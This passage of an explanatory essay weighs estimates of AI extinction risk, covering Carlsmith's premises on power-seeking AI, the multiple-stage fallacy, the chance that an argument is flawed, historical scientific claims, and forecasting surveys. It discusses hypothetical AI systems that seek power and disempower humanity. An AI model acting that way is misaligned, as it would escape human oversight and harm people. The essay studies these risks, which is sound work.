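He also warns readers not to rely on the result. Multiplying low guesses for the premises gave about 1%, multiplying high guesses gave about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Most of his friends and colleagues worry about AI, and he suspects that detailed visions of the future like his usually turn out wrong. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

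The superforecasters find the first half of the argument more convincing than Carlsmith does. Their first three answers multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, but their last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. Part of that gap is about ethics, because the sixth premise asks how bad it would be for humans to lose power. Carlsmith gives this as a reason not to defer to the superforecasters on that premise. The first five answers alone multiply to 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters, still a factor of ten apart.

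News that AI is becoming more capable therefore does little to close the gap. If the superforecasters became certain of the first two premises and changed nothing else, the product of their probabilities would rise by a factor of only 1.4. To close the gap, they would have to change their minds about whether power-seeking systems would do great damage and whether people could stop them. Carlsmith has moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments did little to persuade him, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower.

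### Splitting a claim into more steps

The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is five times the product of their answers. Many people would attribute this difference to the effect Yudkowsky describes in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, where dividing almost any event into stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying makes the event look improbable.

Yudkowsky's example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance of passing each one, which makes his overall chance roughly 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. At 50% each, the remaining two would have left him a 25% chance, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%.

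Yudkowsky blames three errors, the most important of which is failing to update on the earlier stages. Suppose an unknown tennis player must win three matches. There is a 20% chance that she is brilliant and has a 90% chance of winning each match, and an 80% chance that she is ordinary and has a 10% chance of winning each. Her chance of winning the first match is 26%, and using that figure for all three gives her a 1.8% chance of winning them all. The correct answer is 14.7%, because a player who wins her first match is probably brilliant. Her chance in the second match is then 65%, and if she wins that too, her chance in the third is 86%. People find it hard to assign a late stage a probability as high as 86% while the whole run still seems unlikely.

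The other two errors are overlooking alternative routes to the same outcome and preferring middling probabilities. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of AI extinction, suspects that the preference for middling numbers drove Carlsmith's result. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2^*n*, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. His own quick answers to a three-step version gave 77%, and his answers to all six premises gave 69%.

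Carlsmith also tried a three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%, but this is a weak test because he deliberately made his answers consistent. In replies printed alongside Soares's comments, he also doubts that his premises share a cause in the way the tennis matches do, since how hard it is to align AI seems to have little to do with how soon it arrives or how well governments respond. The best link he could suggest was that Yudkowsky, who expects all three to go badly, might be right about things in general.

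The superforecasters' numbers don't prove a bias either, because the product of the median answers can differ from the median of the forecasters' own products even when everyone multiplies correctly. Suppose three forecasters each answer two questions. One answers 50% and 10%, another answers 10% and 50%, and the third answers 10% to both. Their products are 5%, 5% and 1%, so the median product is 5%. But the median answer to each question is 10%, and those medians multiply to 1%. The gap is a factor of five, the same as in the superforecasters' numbers.

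Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that a frozen body could one day be revived "ridiculous". Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), saying that he had used conditional probabilities and knew of no other likely route to revival. He added that businesses routinely predict how many people will become customers by multiplying the rates at each step, and do better than if they guess the total. But businesses can compare each rate with their records, which nobody can do for premises about 2070. Kaufman also asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy, and he is right that two cases, one of them his own, are little evidence. Sceptical forecasters often discount arguments for AI risk just because they have many steps, which is a mistake if the probabilities already account for every step.

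### Whether survival also needs many things to go right

Soares also objects that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as the outcome that requires every condition to hold. Survival can be framed the same way. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and work on it competently. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares offers these numbers only as an illustration, but in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) he puts the probability of ruin within our lifetimes above 90% and describes survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right.

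Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive even if one or more of the three conditions is missing. If the chance of survival in that case is even 30%, the overall chance rises from 22.5% to about 46%.

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, also starts from survival but structures the argument differently. It lists four ways to survive: a scientific barrier prevents powerful AI, humanity bans the research, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would. Any one is enough, so catastrophe requires all four to fail. It argues that each faces serious obstacles and that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence to rule out significant risk.

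With four equally reliable layers, a risk of 0.38% requires each to have about a 75% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed. That sounds reasonable for any one layer, but, as in the tennis example, a world that had failed to ban dangerous research might also be bad at supervising it. Cappelen and colleagues also consider thousands of years and count a loss of human autonomy as destruction, so they may be estimating something different from the superforecasters.

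Answering 50% to every question gives a risk of 1.6% using Carlsmith's premises, 6% using the four layers, and 87.5% using Soares's three conditions for survival. Such a calculation is therefore only as sound as the claim that each item on the list is necessary. Carlsmith thinks arguments differ in this respect. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you has several separate parts, and anyone estimating its probability should multiply the probabilities of those parts.

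A forecaster can add routes that a list leaves out. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds the probabilities of two paths to doom after an AI takeover, one for each of two ways the AI could turn out dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a total must include outcomes without a sudden catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of power, unless the forecaster gives them zero probability. Carlsmith allowed a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit his premises. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that a long list of routes can also inflate a total. A worried writer can usually think of ten routes, and ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a total of about 40%.

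### The chance that the whole argument is flawed

All these calculations assume that the argument itself has no serious flaw. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for dropping that assumption. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the claim that the argument is sound, meaning that its theory and model are good enough for the purpose and its calculations are correct. Then

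P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

where P(*X* | *A*) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. An expert's report supplies only that one term.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Readers think there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is. The formula gives just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of that comes from the chance that the report is flawed. The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors also occur when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo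 nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

One example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared that it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists reasoned that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars, and they calculated a risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The calculation took around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

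The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the safety argument was flawed because it ignored a selection effect, the same one that makes a record of no extinctions less reassuring than it looks. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues use the case to show that expert safety arguments do fail. It also shows that a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is flawed, so P(*X* | not *A*) may be very small. Ord and colleagues concede that this term is the hardest to estimate.

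Independent arguments for the same conclusion are less likely to all be wrong than any one of them is. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the main test case that Ord and colleagues use, had several such arguments. Physicists argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate. If they didn't, they would also be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown such black holes to be harmless. If that was wrong too, the survival of very dense stars showed that black holes would grow too slowly to matter. Ord and colleagues approved of this layering but still thought the collider needed a further safety assessment.

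### What the formula implies for AI

The collider reports argued that a disaster was very unlikely. For AI extinction, the formula is more often useful in the other direction, with an argument that a disaster is likely. Suppose an argument would make AI catastrophe 90% likely if it were sound. A reader gives it only a 5% chance of being sound and would otherwise put the risk at 0.38%. Then

0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 0.38% = 4.9%

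so an argument that the reader is 95% sure is wrong raises the estimate thirteenfold. Someone who hears it and stays at 0.38% must give it less than about a 0.4% chance of being sound, because 0.42% × 90% already comes to 0.38% with no other source of risk. (This assumes that the 0.38% doesn't already reflect the argument.)

A good objection to this reasoning is that even a modest-sounding 5% chance that the argument is sound needs justification. Someone who put catastrophe at 0.38% before hearing the argument was already committed to giving it at most a 0.42% chance of being sound. To reach 5%, they would have to treat the argument's persuasiveness as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 12. If only half of the original risk came by the route the argument describes, the ratio would have to be about 25.

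So the formula still depends on how often persuasive arguments are wrong. If unsound arguments look this good one time in ten and sound ones always do, the chance of soundness rises from 0.42% to about 4%, and the estimate of catastrophe is close to the 3.7% that came from treating the argument's existence as evidence. If unsound arguments look this good half the time, the chance of soundness only doubles. Nobody has collected a fair sample of comparable arguments to find out which rate is closer. The retraction rates are not much help because they come from papers that report data, and speculation about future machines is surely wrong more often.

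Even correct mathematics may not settle whether an argument applies to real AI systems. Several researchers have proved theorems suggesting that AI systems with many different goals would seek power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges such results, including a model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, on five grounds. In terms of the formula, a proof removes most of the doubt about the calculations, but a reader may still doubt whether the systems in the theorem resemble the ones that companies will build.

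The objection treats only the argument as open to doubt, but the 0.38% figure also rests on reasoning that could be wrong, including the choice of reference class. Someone who finds every premise plausible and the conclusion incredible holds probabilities that contradict one another. They have to revise at least one, which could be the one for the conclusion rather than for a premise.

The formula undermines confident low estimates just as much. Suppose someone argues that the chance of AI extinction is one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 2% chance of extinction if it is, the overall estimate is about one in 5,000. To keep the total near one in a million, they would need an argument with less than a one in 20,000 chance of being flawed, or strong separate grounds for thinking AI would be safe even if the argument failed. Ord and colleagues point out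 that the same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates. If an argument implies a 95% risk, but has a 20% chance of being unsound, and the risk would be 5% in that case, the estimate falls to 77%.

Very small probabilities can still be reasonable. A lottery company relies on them every week, and it can justify them by counting the tickets.

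## Four scientific claims that began with a low probability

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Within six years other physicists had discovered nuclear fission, which would provide it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has retold this story to warn people who dismiss the dangers of AI. Continental drift also overcame decades of expert doubt, but extrasensory perception and faster-than-light neutrinos did not, even though the statistical evidence reported for them was far more impressive.

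### The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1939

Rutherford was the world's leading nuclear physicist, and he had a good reason for his doubts. In 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released a lot of energy, but nearly all the protons missed, so accelerating them used far more energy than the splits released. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote his full remark, which covered only "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". A press cable in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) omitted that qualification. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) calls the remark perfectly reasonable in context, and proton beams of that kind never became a source of power.

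Rutherford also argued from the historical record. He told a friend not to worry about atomic disintegration, because if it were possible, it would have happened long ago on a planet as old as the Earth. About two billion years ago, uranium deposits in what is now Gabon did sustain a natural chain reaction, though nobody knew this until 1972. The Earth's survival was therefore good evidence against a runaway explosion but poor evidence against a slower release of energy.

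The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London and soon thought of a mechanism that the proton calculation didn't cover. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel it and nobody has to accelerate it. If some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, each reaction could cause two more. Szilard didn't know which element would do this. His experiments with indium failed, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent application. That month, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons split uranium.

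*America 1938 through November 1940*, a collection of Szilard's recollections, reports that Enrico Fermi first said "Nuts!" when Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi took the idea to him. Fermi then explained that there was a "remote possibility", which he put at 10%, that splitting uranium would release neutrons and allow a chain reaction. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

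Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn tested uranium in a single afternoon. They exposed it to slow neutrons and used a detector that responded only to fast ones, so they could tell new neutrons from those they had supplied. *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons* (Szilard and Zinn, 1939) reports about 50 pulses a minute, and only 5 when a cadmium sheet kept the slow neutrons from reaching the uranium. One minute of counting at that rate gives a likelihood ratio of more than 10^30 in favor of a real effect over a chance fluctuation. The only plausible alternative explanations were a fault or some other source of neutrons. Szilard and Zinn ran controls with lead in place of uranium, and groups led by Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot in Paris found the neutrons independently. Szilard and Zinn estimated that each uranium nucleus released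 about two neutrons when it split.

This settled whether uranium emits neutrons, but not whether anyone could build a working reactor. Fermi and Szilard soon thought they had shown that uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction, until a visitor, George Placzek, pointed out their mistake. The first reactor ran in December 1942. Still, opinion moved quickly because the claim depended on one quantity that a laboratory could measure. Estimates of AI extinction could move as quickly if they depended on such a quantity, but nobody has yet identified one.

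### Continental drift, 1912 to the late 1960s

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and rock formations that stop at one coast continue on the other. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small freshwater reptile, are found only in southern Africa and South America. Ancient glaciers left marks in parts of India and Africa that are now hot.

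Most geologists believed that continents did not move and knew of no force that could move them. Wegener suggested forces from the tides and the Earth's rotation, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these were far too weak to push continents through solid ocean floor. Geologists explained the matching fossils on different continents by land bridges that had since sunk. Anyone who believed in land bridges expected to find the same animals on both coasts whether or not the continents had moved, so for them the fossils had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Land bridges could not explain the matching coastlines, though, and continental rock is too light to sink into the ocean floor.

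Wegener also relied on some bad evidence. He cited longitude measurements that implied Greenland was moving west by many metres a year, hundreds of times its actual speed. Geologists who distrusted those figures were right.

Jeffreys was right about the forces Wegener had named, but rejecting drift on that basis also required assuming that no other force could move the continents. In the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust might carry them. This was close to the modern explanation, but Holmes had no way to test it and persuaded few people.

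The decisive evidence came from the sea floor. Lava preserves the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field has reversed many times. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews reasoned that if new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, it should carry magnetic stripes in the same pattern on both sides of a ridge. Lawrence Morley had the same idea, but journals rejected his paper. In 1966 researchers published an almost perfectly symmetrical magnetic profile from the survey ship *Eltanin* in the South Pacific. The widths of the stripes also matched the reversal dates other scientists had worked out from lava on land.

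Suppose the profile had ten stripe edges on each side, and each had a one in five chance of lining up with its counterpart by accident. The chance of all ten lining up would be about one in 10 million. These figures are illustrative. No rival theory had predicted any symmetry, though, and a faulty magnetometer on the ship could not have produced the agreement with lava on land. By the end of the 1960s most geologists had accepted that continents move.

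Some sceptics about AI extinction object that nobody has explained exactly how a machine would kill everyone. The history of continental drift is a reason not to give that objection too much weight, especially as nobody knows what future machines will be able to do. But Wegener had matching coastlines and fossils to explain, whereas AI extinction has left no such traces, so a person who expects it has to rely more on the mechanism than Wegener did.

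### Faster-than-light neutrinos, 2011 to 2012

In September 2011 physicists at OPERA, a detector beneath the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, announced that neutrinos from CERN, near Geneva, had apparently travelled faster than light. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, timed 16,111 neutrinos over about 730 km and found they arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The combined uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, so the result was six standard deviations (six sigma) from what relativity predicts. If the error estimates were right and the errors followed a bell curve, chance would produce an arrival this early about one time in a billion.

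A century of successful tests of relativity counted against OPERA's claim that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. Neutrinos from a star that astronomers saw explode in 1987 also counted against it, because their speed matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have reached Earth about four years before the light. But they had much less energy than the neutrinos from CERN, so they didn't rule out OPERA's result.

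The OPERA team had been careful. Swiss and German metrology institutes checked the clocks, and surveyors measured the distance to within 20 cm. The satellite receivers were precise enough to record continental drift of less than a centimetre a year. The team compared daytime results with night-time ones, and summer results with those from spring and autumn, and found no significant difference.

The fault was in the cable that carried the time signal underground. The team had measured the delay in this 8.3 km optical fibre in 2006 and 2007, with an uncertainty of 1 nanosecond. When they measured it again in December 2011, it was 73 nanoseconds longer. A bad connection was letting too little light through, which slowed the receiving circuit and made the neutrinos seem early. An oscillator that ran slightly fast had partly hidden the effect by making them seem later. After correcting both errors,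 Adam and colleagues found an early arrival of 6.5 nanoseconds with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4, which is consistent with the speed of light.

The team dated the fault using particles from cosmic rays that pass through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector. The time difference between the two detectors had jumped by about 73 nanoseconds in August 2008 and returned to normal in December 2011. The bad connection had therefore affected all the data in the same way, so comparing day with night had not revealed it.

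More data from the same setup would not have helped either. In autumn 2011 the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos and again found that they arrived early. The time signal still passed through the same connection, so the repeat was not an independent check. A separate detector in the same beam gave a more independent one. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) reported neutrinos travelling at the speed of light, within the margin of error. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) then described a new run with better timing, in which the early arrival shrank to 0.6 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of about 3 nanoseconds.

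### Why a tiny p-value is not a huge likelihood ratio

The one in a billion for OPERA is a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work. *Statistical Issues in Searches for New Physics* (2014) warns against misreading this as a one in a billion chance that neutrinos travel no faster than light. Treating the p-value as a likelihood ratio of a billion is also a mistake, because a likelihood ratio depends on how probable the result is if the claim is true, which the p-value leaves out.

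In *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013), the physicist Louis Lyons gives an example in which nearly equal p-values support opposite conclusions. An experiment should record 1 event on average if there is no new particle and 10 if there is one. It records 10, which gives a p-value of about 1 in 9 million and a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 million in favour of the particle. The experiment then runs for ten times as long, so the expected numbers become 10 and 100, and it records 31. The p-value is slightly smaller than before, but 31 is so far below 100 that the likelihood ratio is now 120 million against the particle.

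Someone who knows only the p-value can still work out a limit. According to Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, under reasonable assumptions the likelihood ratio cannot exceed

1 / (−*e* × *p* × ln *p*)

where *e* is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. A p-value of 0.05, the usual standard in psychology, gives a ratio of at most 2.5. A p-value of one in a billion gives at most about 18 million.

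A p-value can also make evidence look weaker than it is. In October 2015 physicists detected a possible gravitational wave with a significance of only 1.7 sigma. D'Agostini (2016), in *The Waves and the Sigmas*, points out that the same signal had a likelihood ratio of around 10^10 in favour of two merging black holes over background noise.

These ratios compare a claim only with chance or noise, and OPERA's result came from neither. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the timing system had a hidden fault, and that one such fault in ten would make neutrinos seem this early. The result then had a 0.1% chance of appearing even if neutrinos never travel faster than light. The one-in-a-billion probability of a chance error adds almost nothing to that, so the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1,000. With a prior of one in a million, a ratio of 1,000 makes faster-than-light neutrinos about 0.1%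 likely, whereas a ratio of 18 million would have made them about 95% likely.

*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) examined how common hidden errors are by comparing published measurements of the same quantities in several sciences. If researchers had estimated their uncertainties correctly and their errors followed a bell curve, large disagreements would almost never occur. The table gives the results for particle physics. The last column shows the highest possible likelihood ratio for a disagreement of each size, assuming that real discoveries always produce one and errors do so at the observed rate.

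| Disagreement greater than | Expected from chance | Observed | Highest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 1 in 370 | 7.5% | 13 |
| 5 sigma | 1 in 1.8 million | 2.4% | 42 |
| 10 sigma | 1 in 7 × 10^22 | 0.4% | 250 |

These limits are probably too strict for OPERA, whose team took more care than most. For stable particles, which are easier to measure, only 0.05% of the comparisons differed by more than 10 sigma, which allows a ratio of up to 2,000. Even a ratio of 2,000 would raise a prior of one in a million to only 0.2%.

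Particle physicists usually require five sigma before they announce a discovery, and Lyons suggests requiring more than eight for faster-than-light neutrinos. A stricter threshold protects against chance, but *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) notes that an uncorrected fault can produce a false discovery of any significance. If the bad connection had remained in 2012, when the uncertainty was only 3 nanoseconds, an early arrival of 60 nanoseconds would have been a 20-sigma result. Physicists make some allowance for this. *What Makes A Discovery* (2023) observes that many results have passed five sigma without being generally accepted, often because nobody is sure that the experimenters have found all the errors.

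### Extrasensory perception, 2011 to 2023

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, in which people seemed to respond to events that had not yet happened. In the first, 100 people guessed which of two curtains on a screen would open to reveal an erotic picture. The computer chose the curtain at random after each guess, yet the participants were right 53.1% of the time. In another, people seemed to do better on a memory test for words that they practised only afterwards. *Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) gives the combined p-value of the nine experiments as about 1 in 37 billion. Bayarri and colleagues' formula converts that to a likelihood ratio of at most about 560 million.

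Most psychologists did not believe it, mainly because no known physical process would let a future event influence a present guess. In an earlier survey of American academics, 34% of psychologists had called such phenomena impossible, compared with 16% of the other respondents. A critique by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues, published in the same issue as Bem's article, used an illustrative prior of 1 in 10^20.

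Bem and colleagues combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and obtained a likelihood ratio of about 5 billion. Someone who started from that prior of 1 in 10^20 would still give odds of about 20 billion to 1 against. They complain that a sceptic can always choose a prior low enough to defeat any data anyone could reasonably produce.

Ten independent experiments with a likelihood ratio of 100 each would in theory bring a prior of 1 in 10^20 to even odds. But if there is one chance in a thousand that the experiments share a flaw that would produce the same results, their combined ratio cannot exceed 1,000. To reach even odds, the chance of such a flaw would have to be about 1 in 10^20, and no human research is that reliable. So Bem and colleagues are right that no evidence obtainable in practice could overcome this prior. The prior is also hard to justify. Someone who sees one chance in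 a billion that physicists have badly misunderstood time, and a 1% chance that people can sense the future if they have, already has a prior of 1 in 10^11, a billion times higher. The same objection would apply to a prior for AI extinction so low that no possible observation could raise it to a level worth worrying about.

But the sceptics didn't need such an extreme prior. If the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1,000, a prior of one in a million rises to only 0.1%. It was more useful to ask how easily the experiments could have gone wrong. Some critics argued that the effects were too small for eight of the nine experiments to have reached statistical significance, unless Bem had left out some failures or unsuccessful analyses. Bem said he had omitted only one exploratory experiment, which he had reported elsewhere. Bem and colleagues applied nine checks for selective reporting and related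 problems to the 90 experiments, and concluded that eight of the checks supported the overall result. The ninth reduced the average effect from 0.09 to 0.01 standard deviations, which was indistinguishable from zero.

A much larger replication did not find Bem's effect. Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues repeated his first experiment at ten sites with 2,115 people, who got 49.89% of 37,836 guesses right (Eidels, 2023, *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*). If chance were the only source of error, the likelihood ratio would be about 10^34 in favour of pure guessing over a true success rate of 53.1%, the rate Bem had reported. Against a true rate of 50.5% the ratio is only about 15, so the experiment refuted Bem's reported effect but did not rule out every smaller one. A fault in the new experiment could also have hidden a real effect, so the true ratio is much lower than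 10^34. But the researchers had fixed their method and analysis in advance, which left them less room to find what they expected.

Bem's experiments changed some people's minds about research methods in psychology, but not about whether people can see the future. The psychologists Etienne LeBel and Kurt Peters wrote that his work met the normal standards of their field, so psychologists had to revise their beliefs either about time and causality or about those standards. For anyone who thought flawed methods were far more likely than precognition, Bem's results were mainly evidence of flawed methods.

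### The failures that nobody remembers

Two of these four claims were true, but that is no guide to how often improbable claims turn out to be true. People retell the stories of Rutherford and Wegener because the experts were wrong, and they remember OPERA and Bem because the claims were spectacular and failed in public. Most failed claims attract much less attention. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) reports that physicists in the 1960s announced many new particles that other experiments never confirmed. More recently, two detectors at the Large Hadron Collider recorded signs of a particle at about the same mass, with significances of 3.9 and 3.4 sigma. According to *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019), the signal disappeared when more data came in. The physicist Sheldon Stone says in *Pathological Science* that statistically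 impressive results prove wrong "much more often than we would like".

Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 claims and five of them are true. If people remember those five and the ten most colourful failures, a third of the remembered claims will be true, compared with 0.5% of all 1,000. Someone who estimates the base rate from the remembered claims will overestimate the odds that a dismissed claim is true about a hundredfold.

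Bem and colleagues make this mistake when they argue that a missing mechanism is no reason to reject their evidence. They point out that aspirin, electroconvulsive therapy and magnetism all worked before anyone could explain them, but their list includes only effects that turned out to be real. N-rays also lacked an explanation, and dozens of French scientists believed they had seen this supposed form of radiation in 1903 and 1904, but it did not exist.

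A fair count would have to include every claim of a given kind, whether or not it held up. Even in particle physics, where the records are good, Lyons thinks it would be worth checking whether five-sigma claims fail less often than four-sigma ones. *Neutrino Mistakes* (2019) reviews several wrong results in one field and reaches no firm conclusion about how to recognise the next one.

The moonshine story is therefore very weak evidence that experts who dismiss AI extinction are wrong. Experts have dismissed so many things that some were bound to be wrong, and we would still have a story like this if people who dismiss dangers were right 99% of the time. The story does show that leading scientists sometimes misjudge what is possible in their own field, but few sceptics about AI extinction need to deny that.

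## What forecasters say would change their estimates

People who disagree about AI extinction can say in advance how much particular evidence would change their estimates. Suppose someone puts the probability of extinction at 1% if a certain event happens and 0.1% if it doesn't. Those two figures show how strongly the person thinks the event bears on extinction. Researchers collected many such estimates in 2023, after participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament finished it disagreeing about as much as when they started.

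### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI or on other dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged the groups and had everyone argue and forecast again. They offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030.

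Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded the participants who came closest to predicting what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, reports that people who did well at this were less worried. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, who were only five people, had 0.24%. This would count against the higher estimates if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at forecasting extinction. But the superforecasters' advantage may only reflect how well they know one another, since they were better than the experts at predicting other superforecasters but no better at predicting experts.

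The tournament's organisers defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. The experts' median of 3% comes from 29 people, and the superforecasters' 0.38% from 88. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The experts' odds were about 6 times the superforecasters' for this catastrophe, not much less than the 8 times for extinction, so disagreement about how hard it is to kill the last survivors can't be the main reason the two groups differ.

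Disagreement about whether advanced AI will arrive cannot explain most of the gap between the superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates of extinction risk. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or would transform the economy as much as if it could. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. In odds, these are increases by factors of 4.5 and 3.1, which narrowed the gap between the groups from a factor of 9 to a factor of 6.

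The two groups agreed more about funding. When the organisers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risk, both gave the largest share to AI.

### Who answered, and in what words

Forty-two per cent of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. AI extinction has been a central concern of that movement for years, so social influence, as well as knowledge, may help explain the experts' higher estimates. That does not justify discarding the estimates, since some experts presumably attended because they already found the arguments convincing. But the 29 AI experts' judgements are probably not fully independent, because some of them draw on the same conversations.

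The wording of a question can matter even more. Members of the public gave a median answer of 5% to one version of a question about extinction risk, and 1 in 15 million to a reworded version. The odds differ by a factor of about 790,000, or nearly 20 bits, although the people answering the second version had no new information about the danger. The superforecasters and the experts differ by only 3 bits. Most people have no definite number in mind for a very unlikely event, so the wording influences their answer. Forecasters with a track record are surely less suggestible, but they too have had little practice at telling a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.01%.

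Survey questions can confuse even the people who write them. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its report on a 2025 survey because of an error involving a question about how other people would answer.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent estimates range from under 1% to about 50%, and much of that range comes from differences in who answered and what they were asked. In a 2023 survey often used for comparison, 1,321 AI researchers gave the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% range among the audience at a Harvard event, who answered an adapted version of the question before the event began. People who attend an event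 on AI risk are not a representative sample of any wider group. The adapted question also added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" and had respondents choose a range instead of filling in a blank.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the researchers' question. Their answers are far weaker evidence than 241 independent opinions would be, because the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which very likely include reports of the earlier surveys.

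Panels of experts who answer a narrower question give lower figures. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 0.35% and 5% for an event of that size. The newer estimates are no higher despite four years of rapid AI progress, but the comparison is rough because the two panels contain different people. The forecast for 2030 also covered eight years in 2022 but only four in 2026, so the estimated near-term risk per year has risen.

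The new panel also includes superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found few differences between their predictions and the experts'. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect more AI progress.

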